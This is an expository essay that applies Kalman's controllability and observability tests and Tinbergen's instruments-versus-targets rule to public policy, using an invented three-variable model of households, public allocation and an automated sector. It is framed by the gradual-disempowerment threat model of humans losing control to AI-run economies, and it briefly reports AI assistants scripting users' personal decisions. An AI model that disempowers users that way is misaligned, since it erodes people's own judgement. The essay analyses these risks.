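# Controllability and observability applied to societies and public policy

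## The question, the terms and a small model to test

Controllability and observability are properties of a system that changes over time. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if a finite record of its inputs and measurements is enough to work out its state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave both ideas their exact form in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), with cars, aircraft and chemical reactors as his examples. Economists took them up in the 1970s, mostly to study how governments steer output, employment and prices, as Neck recounts in *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy* (2008).

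A society is controllable if people can still bring about what they want through votes, budgets, laws and purchases, and observable if they can see what is happening. Control theory gives exact answers about equations. Whether an answer also holds for a country depends on how well the equations describe it, and sometimes only a qualitative lesson applies.

### Why the question comes up now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without a sudden takeover by AI systems. People exert some of this influence explicitly, by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies or buying according to their values. The rest is implicit. Firms, armies and ministries need human workers and human judgement to run, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever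 their leaders wanted.

Their economic argument is that if machines did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of income and household demand would have less influence on what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. They also point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them, and they expect something similar of a government that lives on taxes from automated firms. These losses of influence can also reinforce each other, since a company with more economic power can lobby for laws that give it still more.

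This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison. Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics to detect the process. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of unsupervised AI spending. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

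Several of these metrics measure how much AI does rather than how much people can still change. A country with a high AI share of GDP could have a legislature that redirects the proceeds at will, while a country with a low share could have one whose decisions affect nobody. Controllability concerns this difference in legislative power, and observability concerns whether the published numbers together would reveal it.

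*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a large study of disempowerment in individual users' real conversations with AI assistants. In some conversations, assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, and users appeared to carry them out word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower users also became more common over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. The study concerns individual beliefs and choices, so it leaves open whether an electorate can still change a public budget.

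*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. Anyone predicting when influence will run out has to address this objection. A controllability test uses the strengths of the connections on a given date, so it works equally well if progress stops.

### States, inputs, measurements and targets

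A government's debt is one of the simplest social systems to model. Suppose the debt is 100, interest is 3% a year, and the government runs a deficit of 2 before interest. Next year's debt is then 1.03 × 100 + 2 = 105. The debt is the state (x), and the deficit is the input (u), a quantity the steering party can set. In economic policy, an input is usually called an instrument.

Kalman defined the state as the smallest collection of numbers that one must know now to predict how the system will behave, given the future inputs. The debt meets this definition because next year's figure is the same whether the debt reached 100 by rising or by falling.

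A measurement (y) is a quantity that somebody observes. It may combine several state variables, as total public debt combines central and local debt, and it may contain error. A target (z) is an outcome the steering party cares about. If the finance minister worries about the interest bill, the target is 0.03 times the debt. Measurements and targets may differ, because governments publish many figures that nobody wants to steer and people want some outcomes that no office measures.

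We need matrices to track more than one state variable. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and each row holds the weights for one result. Suppose next year's employment equals 0.9 times this year's employment plus 0.2 times this year's investment, and next year's investment equals 0.1 times this year's employment plus 0.7 times this year's investment. The matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). If employment is 10 and investment is 5 this year, next year's values are 10 and 4.5.

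The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. If one spending programme raises employment by 1 and prices by 2, and another raises employment by 2 and prices by 4, the columns (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and the rank is 1. Any mix of the programmes then moves employment and prices along a single line. If the second programme instead raised prices by only 1, the rank would be 2. The government could then raise employment by 1 without changing prices by cutting the first programme by a third of a unit and expanding the second by two thirds.

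The general form of a linear system in discrete time is:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t)   = C x(t)
z(t)   = F x(t)
```

Here t counts time steps. The matrix A holds the effects of the current state on the next state, and B holds the effects of the inputs. C gives the measurements, and F gives the targets. With n state variables and m inputs, A is n × n and B is n × m. "Linear" means that effects add up and scale, so doubling the deficit doubles its effect, whether in a boom or a slump.

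### What Kalman set out to do

Kalman took Claude Shannon's theory of information as his model. Shannon had found laws of communication that hold for any device, and Kalman wanted similar laws for control. He asked what kind of information, and how much, a desired type of control requires. He also asked what properties relevant to control a system has when nobody can alter the system itself. *Kalman 1960*, a historical study, gives the state-space theory equal weight with two of his other contributions from that year, the Kalman filter for estimating a state from noisy data and the theory of linear quadratic optimal control.

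One of his examples carries over easily to public policy. Two identical processes run side by side, driven by the same input. Engineers of the time would have cancelled a common factor in the equations and treated the pair as a single process. The input can steer the sum of the two, but it has no effect on a certain other combination of them. Similarly, if two identical regions receive grants from one national fund under a fixed formula, the national government can raise or lower the total but cannot influence the gap between the regions.

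Definitions of "controllable" differ slightly. Kalman called a state controllable if some input brings it back to zero in finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes from him the version now in common use, in which the input can take the system from any state to any other. The two definitions can give different answers for a system whose next state does not depend on its present one. Such a system returns to zero in one step without any input, but its inputs may be unable to move it anywhere else. Kalman ruled this out by assuming that A is non-singular, which means that the previous state can always be calculated from the present one and the inputs.

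Gilbert notes that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available measurements. Kalman reduced controllability to a rank condition on a matrix built from A and B, and observability to a rank condition on a matrix built from A and C. A standard problem in control is to hold a system near a desired state with the lowest total error. Kalman showed that, for the class of systems he treated, this problem has a proper solution only if the system is both controllable and observable.

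"Controllable" means less here than in ordinary speech. A controllable system need not stay where the inputs put it, and it may pass through terrible states on the way there. The definition also sets no limit on the size of the inputs. Kalman proved that inputs can return a controllable continuous-time system to zero in any length of time, however short. On paper, a controllable economy could therefore leave a recession in an afternoon, but this would take an absurdly large budget.

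In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, Kalman (1968) observed that neither concept means anything for a dynamical system in the classical sense. That older idea was modelled on the solar system, which has no inputs or outputs. A society has no predefined inputs and outputs either, so somebody has to assign them before the concepts can be applied.

### Choices that come before any test

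The first choice is who does the steering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that one group may be in control while another in the same situation is not. If the legislature is steering, its budget decisions are the inputs. If the electorate is steering, the legislature becomes part of the system, responding to votes with its own habits and delays, and the inputs are only ballots, purchases and strikes. The same country could therefore be controllable by its legislature but not by its voters.

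Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Kalman's controllability concerns only whether goals can be achieved, not how they are set or how reliably they are met. A parliament that cannot agree on its goals has lost control by Chin and colleagues' definition, even if the economy is controllable in Kalman's sense. Control is harder still when separate decision-makers have separate instruments. Neck considers dynamic game theory, which deals with several decision-makers over time, the most promising approach for an empirically useful theory of economic policy.

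Whether a variable is a state or an input depends on who is steering. A tax rate is an input for the finance ministry, which can set it, but a shopkeeper has to take it as given. Neck describes how, in the 1950s, the engineer-turned-economist A. W. Phillips added government spending to a closed model of national income as a quantity that politicians could set freely. The change added one term to the equations, and in economic terms it meant the end of laissez-faire.

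A list of state variables can also be too short. If a budget takes two years to turn into clinics, this year's clinics and budget are not enough to predict next year's clinics. The state must also include last year's budget. The same applies to slower variables such as trust in the tax office. If trust affects how much tax people pay and the model omits it, anyone estimating the model will attribute its effects to some other variable.

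Controllability also depends on the time step. Kalman showed that a system can be controllable when its inputs vary continuously but not when they change only at fixed intervals. This happens only to systems that oscillate, and only at particular intervals. For example, if output and the capital stock go through a regular eight-year swing and the government can reset its budget only every four years, the swing carries the economy to the mirror image of its starting position between resets. Every budget therefore pushes along the same line, and no sequence of budgets can take the economy from the baseline to a state off that line, though yearly budgets could. For real governments, the time step is often set by the calendar of quarterly accounts, annual budgets and elections every four or five years.

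A modeller must also decide what to include in the model, and whatever is left out becomes a constant or a disturbance. A model of the economy alone treats law and public opinion as fixed, so it misses the feedback that worries Kulveit and colleagues. In that feedback, company profits fund lobbying and advertising, which change law and public opinion, and these in turn affect profits. A wider model can include this loop, but it also has to include quantities that are hard to measure, such as how strongly a population holds an idea, and each of them needs coefficients.

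The difficulty of finding the coefficients was raised from the start. In the printed discussion of Kalman's 1960 paper, J. Bray of Britain said that for systems with 40 to 100 state variables, the real difficulty was how to run experiments that would determine them, and that most of the elements in such systems are somewhat nonlinear. Kalman replied that these problems deserved serious attention, and conceded to another critic that his results were for linear systems. Bray was talking about industrial plants, which are easier to experiment on than societies.

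For societies there are roughly three sources:

- Economists estimate whole models from past data. Neck cites Robert Pindyck's small quarterly model of the US economy after the Korean War, a linear system in exactly the form above. From September 1972 staff at the US Federal Reserve Board used control methods to prepare recommendations on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Neck stresses that the estimated coefficients are themselves random variables, and that every equation carries an error term.
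- Economists also study what followed an unexpected policy move, such as a surprise rise in interest rates. This gives the response to one instrument, and says little about the rest of A.
- Where data are thin, specialists draw diagrams of what affects what. A diagram settles which entries of A are zero and perhaps the signs of the others, but not their sizes.

An estimated model supports calculation, with due allowance for error. A diagram supports only conclusions that hold for almost any strength of its arrows.

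Treating the matrix A as fixed is a modelling choice. An engineer can redesign a machine, but an economist, as Neck notes, usually cannot change the internal relations of an economy. Governments can, however, shorten the delay before information arrives or a decision takes effect, and such a reform changes the system itself.

### The Social Responsibility Stack

A recent attempt to make these choices for a system of people and software comes from Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*. The stack is a six-layer scheme for governing AI systems in use, for example software that helps an emergency room decide which patients to see first. Basir writes it in state-space form, with general functions in place of matrices:

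```
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
y(t)   = h(x(t)) + v(t)
```

The state includes the version of the AI model, shifts in its data, the settings of its interface, and the habits of the people around it, such as how much they rely on it and how often they overrule it. The inputs are interventions such as tighter thresholds, limits on use, more human review, or a return to an earlier version. The term w represents disturbances such as institutional change or deliberate attack, and v represents measurement noise, biased sampling and late reports.

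Time is measured in decision events or audit windows, not seconds. Some inputs, such as a block on a single uncertain output, act quickly. Others, such as an order to retrain the model, take longer because they need a governance board's decision.

The four main measurements are drift in fairness between groups, preservation of autonomy, mental burden on users and clarity of explanations. Autonomy is one minus the share of decisions that the system makes without meaningful human review. If 150 of 1,000 decisions are made without that review, the score is 0.85, which is above the minimum of 0.80 in Basir's sample scorecard. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same symbol for one minus the share of user actions that are forced or irreversible, so a hospital could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

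Basir gives no formulas for f and h, doesn't specify the number of state variables and runs no rank test. He calls the formulation "illustrative rather than prescriptive", which is fair, but these omissions leave Kalman's questions about controllability and observability unanswered. When a score crosses its threshold, the scheme selects the smallest intervention that brings the system back within bounds by the next step. This assumes that some permitted intervention can do so, which the equations don't guarantee. They also don't guarantee that the four scores can distinguish between states that need different interventions. Doctors who overrule the software because they know better could produce the same scores as doctors who distrust all software, though the two cases call for opposite remedies. The stack also covers only one deployed AI system and its surroundings, which is far less than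 a society.

### A model with three quantities

A test needs numbers. The following model is an invention for illustration, and nobody estimated its coefficients from data. It has three state variables, each a deviation from some baseline level, so that negative values make sense:

- x1, the services that households receive, such as health care, schooling and housing
- x2, the public allocation to households
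- x3, investment by an automated sector, meaning firms that run with very little human labour

Each time step is one year. The steering party is a legislature, and its only input, u, is its yearly decision to raise or lower the allocation.

```
x1(t+1) = 0.8 x1(t) + 0.5 x2(t)
x2(t+1) = 0.6 x2(t) + a x3(t) + b u(t)
x3(t+1) = c x2(t) + d x3(t)
```

In matrix form, A has the rows (0.8, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.6, a) and (0, c, d), and B is the column (0, b, 0). Four of the coefficients have letters because their values are open to argument.

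| Coefficient | What it stands for | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| a | effect of automated investment on next year's public allocation | -0.2 |
| b | effect of the legislature's decision on the allocation | 1 |
| c | effect of the allocation on automated investment | 0 |
| d | share of automated investment that persists into the next year | 0.9 |

The negative sign of a follows two arguments from Kulveit and colleagues: automated firms may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and a state funded by taxes on those firms has less reason to spend on its citizens. These arguments don't establish the value of -0.2. Setting c to zero means that what households receive does not affect the automated sector. Someone who thinks household demand still guides automated firms would choose a nonzero c.

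Suppose services stand at 10, the allocation at 4 and automated investment at 5, and the legislature chooses u = 1. Next year's services are 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, the allocation is 0.6 × 4 - 0.2 × 5 + 1 = 2.4, and automated investment is 4.5. The year after, services fall to 9.2 because the allocation was smaller. Keeping the allocation at 4 in the first year would have required u = 2.6. Households notice no effect from a decision for two years, because it changes the allocation after one year and services a year later.

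At the base values, A is non-singular (its determinant is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432), so the two versions of "controllable" are equivalent. C and F are still to be chosen. If people care only about the services they receive, F is the row (1, 0, 0). If the statistical office publishes only the allocation, C is (0, 1, 0), and the legislature has to infer the other two quantities from that one series.

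## Testing whether the inputs can move the whole system

The legislature in the three-variable model sets one number a year, but the system's state consists of three numbers. One a year may still be enough to control all three, because decisions from different years have had different lengths of time to affect the system. Kalman's rank condition tests whether a series of such decisions can move the state in every direction.

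### Deriving the rank condition

Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, derives the condition by applying the state equation repeatedly, starting from x(0):

```
x(1) = A x(0)   + B u(0)
x(2) = A^2 x(0) + AB u(0)   + B u(1)
x(3) = A^3 x(0) + A^2B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2)
```

The first term in each line is where the system would be without any input. The other terms are the effects of the inputs, and the power of A is the number of years each effect has had to spread. At the model's base values, B is (0, 1, 0), so a decision to spend one unit more first raises only the allocation. A year later the effect is AB = (0.5, 0.6, 0), so services are 0.5 higher and 0.6 of the extra allocation remains. After another year the effect is A^2B = (0.7, 0.36, 0).

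The same pattern continues for n steps:

```
x(n) = A^n x(0) + B u(n-1) + AB u(n-2) + ... + A^(n-1)B u(0)
```

The blocks B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B, placed side by side, form the controllability matrix K. By choosing the inputs, the steering party can add any weighted sum of K's columns, and nothing else, to A^n x(0), the state the system would reach without inputs. If K has rank n, its columns span the whole state space, so some choice of inputs makes up the difference between that state and the one the steering party wants. If the rank is lower, n steps of input cannot move the system in some directions.

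If a legislature cannot get from the baseline to some state in three years, more time does not help, because of the Cayley-Hamilton theorem. For any n × n matrix A, the theorem says that A^n is a weighted sum of the lower powers I, A, ..., A^(n-1), where I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. At the model's base values, A^3 = 2.3 A^2 - 1.74 A + 0.432 I. Multiplying by B gives A^3B = (0.74, 0.216, 0), which is a mix of the three columns already in K. The next column, A^4B, is a mix of the three before it, and the same is true of every later column.

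A linear system with n state variables is therefore controllable exactly when K has rank n. Żak also shows that the rank rises by at least one with each new block until it reaches its maximum. Extra instruments can therefore save time. A controllable system with three state variables and one instrument may need three years to reach a given state, but with two independent instruments two years are always enough. *Controllability, Observability, Realizability, and Stability of Dynamic Linear Systems* (Davis, Gravagne and colleagues, 2009) extended the condition to uneven time steps, for systems whose change over each step is proportional to the step's length. A legislature that faces early elections has uneven steps.

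With a single input, K is square, so it has rank n exactly when its determinant is not zero. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman recounts that R. V. Gamkrelidze, a member of Lev Pontryagin's school in the Soviet Union, used this determinant in 1957. He needed it to exclude awkward cases from the problem of steering a system in the shortest time. Kalman turned it into a general test of what inputs can do to a system.

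### Applying it to the three-variable model

At the base values, where c is zero, all three columns of K end in zero, so the rank is 2. The legislature can bring services and the allocation to any pair of values, but automated investment keeps 90% of its deviation from the baseline each year regardless of the budget.

If c is not zero, the determinant is:

```
det K = -c (0.5 d - 0.4) b^3
```

At d = 0.9 this equals -0.05 c b^3, which is non-zero as long as b and c are. The rank is then 3, so the single yearly decision can steer all three quantities. The coefficient a does not appear in the formula, so the rank stays the same however much pressure the automated sector puts on the public budget, because the legislature can always offset that pressure in its next decision.

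### Testing one mode at a time

The rank of K shows how many directions the inputs can reach, but it does not directly show what they cannot reach. A second test gives the same yes-or-no answer and also identifies what is out of reach. It uses the system's modes, which are patterns that each grow or shrink at their own rate.

At the base values, one of the model's modes has services 10 below the baseline, the allocation 2 below and automated investment 3 above. If the legislature does nothing, all three deviations shrink by 10% a year and keep the same proportions. To find how much of a mode a given state contains, one takes a weighted sum of the state variables. The weights form a row q that satisfies qA = sq, where s is the factor by which the mode changes each year (its eigenvalue). Multiplying the state equation by q gives:

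```
q x(t+1) = s q x(t) + qB u(t)
```

If qB is zero, the input drops out of this equation, and no policy can change how much of the mode is present. By the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test, a system is controllable exactly when qB is non-zero for every such q. Textbooks usually write this as the condition that the matrix [sI - A, B] has rank n for every eigenvalue s of A.

One half of the proof starts from a q with qA = sq and qB = 0. Then qAB = s qB = 0, and the same holds for every later block of K. So qK = 0, and the rank of K is below n. For the other half, Żak starts from a K with rank below n and changes coordinates to split the system into a part the inputs reach and a part they do not. The second part may influence the first, but the first does not influence the second, so the second has its own modes. The weights for any of these modes give a q with qB = 0.

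With c = 0 the model has this split form already, and the test gives the following:

| Weighted sum of the state | Share kept each year | Effect of one unit of u |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2.5 x2 + 5 x3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 x2 + 2 x3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| x3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means that the existing inputs cannot move x3, so a new instrument would have to affect x3 to help. A tax on automated firms that lowered their investment would do this and give the matrix full rank, but a second household programme would leave x3 unchanged, even if it raised services directly.

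Gilbert published a special case of this test in 1963. Vasile Popov, Vitold Belevitch and Malo Hautus developed the general version later in the decade, and Kalman credits a form of it to W. Hahn.

When two modes change at the same rate, the test has to cover every mixture of them. For example, equal grants from one national fund affect each of the two identical regions, so a check of each region separately finds a non-zero effect. That check misses the difference between the regions, which changes at the same rate but is unaffected by the grants.

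### A coincidence that breaks controllability

The determinant is also zero when d is exactly 0.8, even if c is nonzero. Services and automated investment then both keep 80% of their deviation from the baseline each year. One unit of allocation changes services by 0.5 and automated investment by c, both a year later. If c = 0.1 and the system starts at the baseline, services will always be five times as far from it as automated investment. The combination 0.1 x1 - 0.5 x3 shrinks by 20% a year regardless of the allocation. This resembles Kalman's pair of identical processes, except that services and automated investment are different quantities that happen to fade at the same rate.

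The legislature can bring either services or automated investment to any level, so neither variable is uncontrollable by itself, but the legislature cannot choose both levels freely. Kalman warns in his 1968 lectures against speaking loosely of "uncontrollable states". The states that inputs can reach form a definite subspace, but what counts as the remainder depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

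Two coefficients of a real economy will hardly ever be exactly equal. In 1957 Kalman tried to prove a lemma that systems are almost always controllable, and in 1968 he judged it true after a small technical correction. The case c = 0 is different because the connection is absent, and small changes in the other coefficients do not restore it. Tests that use only the connections, described later, rely on this difference.

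### What full rank does not guarantee

Set a = -0.2, b = 1, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, so that the rank is 3. Suppose the legislature wants services to be 1 above the baseline in three years, with the allocation and automated investment back at the baseline. Only one sequence of three decisions achieves this:

| Year | Services | Allocation | Automated investment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -20 |
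| 1 | 0 | -20 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | -10 | 18 | -2 | -11.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

To gain one unit of services, the legislature first has to cut the allocation by 20, and in the second year services are 10 below the baseline. The cut is needed to lower automated investment, which would otherwise end up too high. No government would adopt this plan, and its second year would harm many households.

A longer plan could use smaller swings, but a system closer to the coincidence at d = 0.8 needs larger ones. With d = 0.81 instead of 0.9, the three decisions become -200, 282 and -101.2, and at d = 0.8 no plan exists. The rank stays at 3 until d reaches 0.8, where it falls to 2, even though the practical difficulty grows as d approaches that value.

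The plan also works only if the legislature can cut the allocation as well as raise it. The rank condition assumes that cuts are as available as increases and have equal and opposite effects. In practice, a government can close a hospital in a year but need ten to open another, and many benefits are much easier to introduce than to withdraw. If this legislature could only raise the allocation, it could not reach the goal in the table, because every increase would lift automated investment in later years and nothing would bring it back down in time.

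Now let b fall from 1 to 0.001, perhaps because most of the money now goes to obligations that the legislature no longer sets. A budget decision then has a thousandth of its former effect on what households are allocated. The determinant contains b^3, which is tiny but not zero, so the rank is still 3, but the decisions in the table become -20,000, 30,000 and -11,200. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence, which a rank test would not detect until no influence remained. Summers and Lygeros (2013), in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, discuss graded measures of controllability based on the input energy needed to reach a state.

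The gain in the table does not last either. Services slip from 1 to 0.8 in the fourth year, because the allocation was at the baseline in year 3 and a new decision takes two years to reach services. A constant input u can hold a state x only if x = Ax + Bu. In the model, this means that the allocation and automated investment must each be 0.4 times services. To hold services at 1, the legislature must therefore accept a value of 0.4 for both and make a decision of 0.24 every year. It can reach states throughout the three-dimensional space, but it can hold only those on a single line. One instrument gives one such line here, however many dimensions the state has.

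This matters to anyone who takes "controllable" to mean "able to secure". A population usually wants adequate housing or health care year after year, and reaching an adequate level only briefly is of little use to it.

### When an unreachable mode matters

A system that fails the rank test may still be manageable. With c = 0 and d = 0.9, the legislature has no influence on automated investment, but any deviation from the baseline shrinks by itself, halving about every six and a half years. The legislature only has to compensate for the effects in the meantime. If automated investment starts 5 above the baseline, it takes 1 unit from the following year's allocation and about 0.35 ten years later.

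A system is stabilisable if every mode the inputs cannot reach dies out by itself. Peet's *Modern Control Systems* gives an equivalent definition, that the inputs can make the state approach zero, though not necessarily in finite time. In a discrete-time model like this one, a mode dies out if its eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. To check stabilisability, one can therefore run the mode-by-mode test only on the modes that persist or grow.

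Now suppose that c is still zero but d is 1.05, so the deviation in automated investment grows by 5% a year. The rank is 2, as before, but the system is no longer stabilisable. To keep the allocation at the baseline, the legislature has to add 1 unit in the first year and about 11.5 units fifty years later, and the amount keeps growing. Whether it can keep this up depends on limits to its inputs, which the rank test leaves out.

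Limits on the size of the inputs matter even in a controllable system. Kalman described in 1960 how limited inputs can still remove a deviation of any size in modes that do not grow, but can remove a deviation in a growing mode only while it is below a certain size. A government with limited means that waits too long may therefore lose the ability to reverse a growing trend, even though its instruments and the rank of K have not changed.

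If the system is controllable, a fixed rule can stabilise it. One of the main theorems in Kalman's 1968 lectures is that a rule that sets the inputs from the current state can give the modes any chosen rates if and only if the system is controllable. Take d = 1.05 and c = 0.1. If the legislature does nothing, one mode keeps its full size forever. Suppose it adopts the rule u = -0.25 x3, which cuts the allocation by a quarter of any excess in automated investment. The modes then keep 90%, 80% and 75% of their size each year, so every deviation fades. However, the legislature can influence the automated sector only through household spending, so it restrains the sector by giving households less.

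Stabilisability is also a yes-or-no property, and the test can be too weak. An unreachable mode that shrinks by 1% a year passes, even though it takes 69 years to halve. For people living under it, this differs little from a mode that grows by 1% a year, which fails.

### Rank in large models with estimated coefficients

The rank of K can be found by hand for a three-variable model, but with forty variables, rounding errors become a problem even for a computer. The slowest-fading modes dominate high powers of A. Suppose one mode keeps 90% of its size each year and another keeps 30%. By the fortieth block of K, the second has shrunk relative to the first by a factor of about 4 × 10^18, while ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits. The later columns of K therefore point in almost the same direction, and the rounding errors are larger than the remaining differences between them.

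Mehrmann and Van Dooren (2014), in *Basic Numerical Methods and Software for Computer Aided Control Systems Design*, conclude that none of the standard textbook tests is fit for direct use in software. They describe K as highly corrupted by rounding and say the mode-by-mode test takes an extremely large amount of computation. A third test looks for a feedback rule that changes all the eigenvalues, but nearly every system would pass it because rounding shifts the computed eigenvalues slightly even without feedback.

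One recommended method sorts the state into layers. The first layer contains the directions that the inputs affect directly, the second contains those that the first layer affects, and so on. If part of the state is left over and no layer affects it, the inputs cannot move it. At each stage, the program has to distinguish weak connections from rounding errors. It does this using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions.

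In the example with c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the singular values of K are about 1.33, 0.69 and 0.0055. If the squares of the three yearly decisions add up to 1, the legislature can move the state by up to 1.33 in the easiest direction but only 0.0055 in the hardest. A program that treats singular values below a cut-off of 0.001 as zero reports rank 3, while a cut-off of 0.01 gives rank 2. A cut-off close to the rounding error makes sense when the coefficients are exact. Economists often know theirs to only one or two digits, so a sensible cut-off would be much higher, and the reported rank may depend on it. The units also matter, because recording automated investment in millions rather than billions multiplies one row of K by a thousand.

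Errors in the coefficients are a more serious problem for societies than rounding. Liu and Barabási (2016) write in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that an exact analysis needs a map of the connections, a description of the dynamics and precise parameter values, and that at least one of these is missing for most complex systems. Even in human cells, which biologists can experiment on, the available maps covered less than 20% of the potential interactions between proteins.

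Suppose the true value of c is zero, but it is estimated at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. Putting 0.02 into the formula gives rank 3, which implies that the legislature can steer the automated sector. Estimates are almost never exactly zero, so a rank test on freely estimated coefficients will nearly always indicate that the system is controllable, whether or not it is.

A more informative measure is how far the coefficients would have to move before the system became uncontrollable. Paige (1981) proposed using this distance to measure controllability in *Properties of numerical algorithms related to computing controllability*. In the example, changing c by 0.02, less than one standard error, makes the system uncontrollable. The estimate is therefore consistent with the legislature having either some influence on automated investment or none.

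## Counting policy instruments against policy goals

A finance minister who wants more jobs, stable prices and less debt needs to know how many policy instruments this will take. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked this out in the early 1950s, before Kalman published his tests. According to *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011), Tinbergen had built econometric models of the Dutch and US economies in the 1930s and became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945.

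Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, described a policy problem as an ordinary economic model with the knowns and unknowns swapped. A forecaster calculates employment from next year's known tax rate, whereas a minister starts from the desired level of employment and calculates the tax rate needed to reach it.

### Tinbergen's rule

Let u be the list of instrument settings and z the list of targets, both measured as deviations from what would happen if policy stayed the same. A static linear model, which ignores the time that effects take, has the form:

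```
z = M u
```

Each entry of M is the effect of one unit of one instrument on one target. Under Tinbergen's rule, a government can reach any target values if it has at least as many independent instruments as independent targets. In matrix terms, the rank of M must equal the number of targets (full row rank). Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, calls this static controllability. If there are equal numbers of instruments and targets, only one setting of the instruments gives the desired result, but spare instruments give the government a choice of settings.

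Suppose one unit of a spending programme raises output by 1 and prices by 2, and one unit of tax cuts raises output by 0.5 and prices by 1. M has the rows (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Both instruments move prices twice as much as output, so the rank is 1. If the government wants output to rise by 1 and prices by 2, it can use one unit of spending, two units of tax cuts or a suitable mixture. If it wants output to rise by 1 with prices unchanged, no combination of the two will achieve it. The rule covers all possible goals, so a government that fails it may still be able to meet its own goals.

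If a unit of tax cuts raises prices by 0.8 instead of 1, the rank becomes 2, and the government can raise output by 1 without changing prices. However, it has to reduce the spending programme by 4 units and cut taxes by 10 units. As with Kalman's test, full rank does not guarantee that the required changes are of a reasonable size.

*On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (Tobin, 1990) argues that monetary and fiscal policy, the two standard instruments for managing demand, are collinear with respect to full employment and price stability. Apart from small and temporary effects on exchange rates, they move employment and prices in the same proportions. The mix of the two does affect how output divides between investment and consumption. If the government also has a target for investment, M gains a third row and its rank rises to 2. The government can then choose the level of investment and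 one point on a fixed line of employment and price combinations, but still cannot choose employment and prices separately.

Accounting can also make instruments dependent on each other. In *Macroeconomic Policy in a Dynamic Two Country Model* (Aoki and Calzoneri, 1977), each government chooses its spending, taxes, money supply, debt and foreign reserves. Any deficit or purchase of reserves requires new money or new debt, so once a government has chosen all but one of these quantities, its budget determines the last.

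Politicians sometimes assign one instrument to each goal, such as the tax rate to the budget balance, the exchange rate to the balance of payments, and wages to employment. This works exactly only if each instrument affects no other goal. Ministries can also decide one after another if the effects run in one direction. For example, if the tax rate affects both the budget and employment but wages affect only employment, the finance ministry can set taxes first and the labour ministry can adjust wages afterwards. Usually the effects run both ways, so the ministries have to work out all the settings together.

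The number of usable instruments can change from year to year. Nominal wages in industrial countries hardly ever fall, so wages stop being an instrument when the solution requires a wage cut. The government then has to find another instrument or give up a target.

### Too few instruments

The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil dealt with a shortage of instruments by replacing fixed targets with flexible ones. The government states how much missing each target matters, then chooses the policy with the lowest total loss, usually a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the targets.

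Suppose the government in the rank-1 example wants output to rise by 1 with prices unchanged. If output rises by s, prices rise by 2s. With equal weights on the two goals, the loss is (s - 1)² + (2s)², which is lowest at s = 0.2, where output rises by 0.2 and prices by 0.4. If the government gives output four times the weight of prices, the best s is 0.5, so output rises by 0.5 and prices by 1.

Someone has to set the weights. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had earlier proposed maximising a social preference function, to be derived from interviews with policymakers. Squaring the misses also treats overshooting a target as just as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. Neck points out that economists disagree on whether a country can overshoot full employment at all.

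Theil's problem has a solution even when there are too few instruments, so finding a best policy does not show that the government has enough of them. In the example with equal weights, the best policy has a loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for doing nothing. A second independent instrument would reduce the loss to zero.

### Preston's dynamic version

Tinbergen's rule concerns the levels at which an economy settles, and the economist Culbertson saw no clear use for it where each variable follows a path over time. Preston answered by dividing the policy problem in two. The static part is to choose an equilibrium, using Tinbergen's rule or, if there are too few instruments, a loss function like Theil's. The dynamic part is to move the economy from its present state to that equilibrium in finite time, and Kalman's rank condition determines whether this is possible.

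Neck credits articles by Preston (1974) and Masanao Aoki (1975) with interpreting controllability as the dynamic counterpart of Tinbergen's rule. Preston and Adrian Pagan developed the static and dynamic theory together in a 1982 book.

Preston calls every state variable a dynamic target. A "square" policy system has as many independent instruments as state variables. The matrix B has full rank by itself, so the controllability matrix K also has full rank, whatever the connections in A. A square system that passes Tinbergen's test is therefore always dynamically controllable.

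A "rectangular" system has fewer instruments than state variables, so the instruments must affect some of those variables indirectly, through the connections in the matrix A. Most realistic models are rectangular, partly because delays add state variables.

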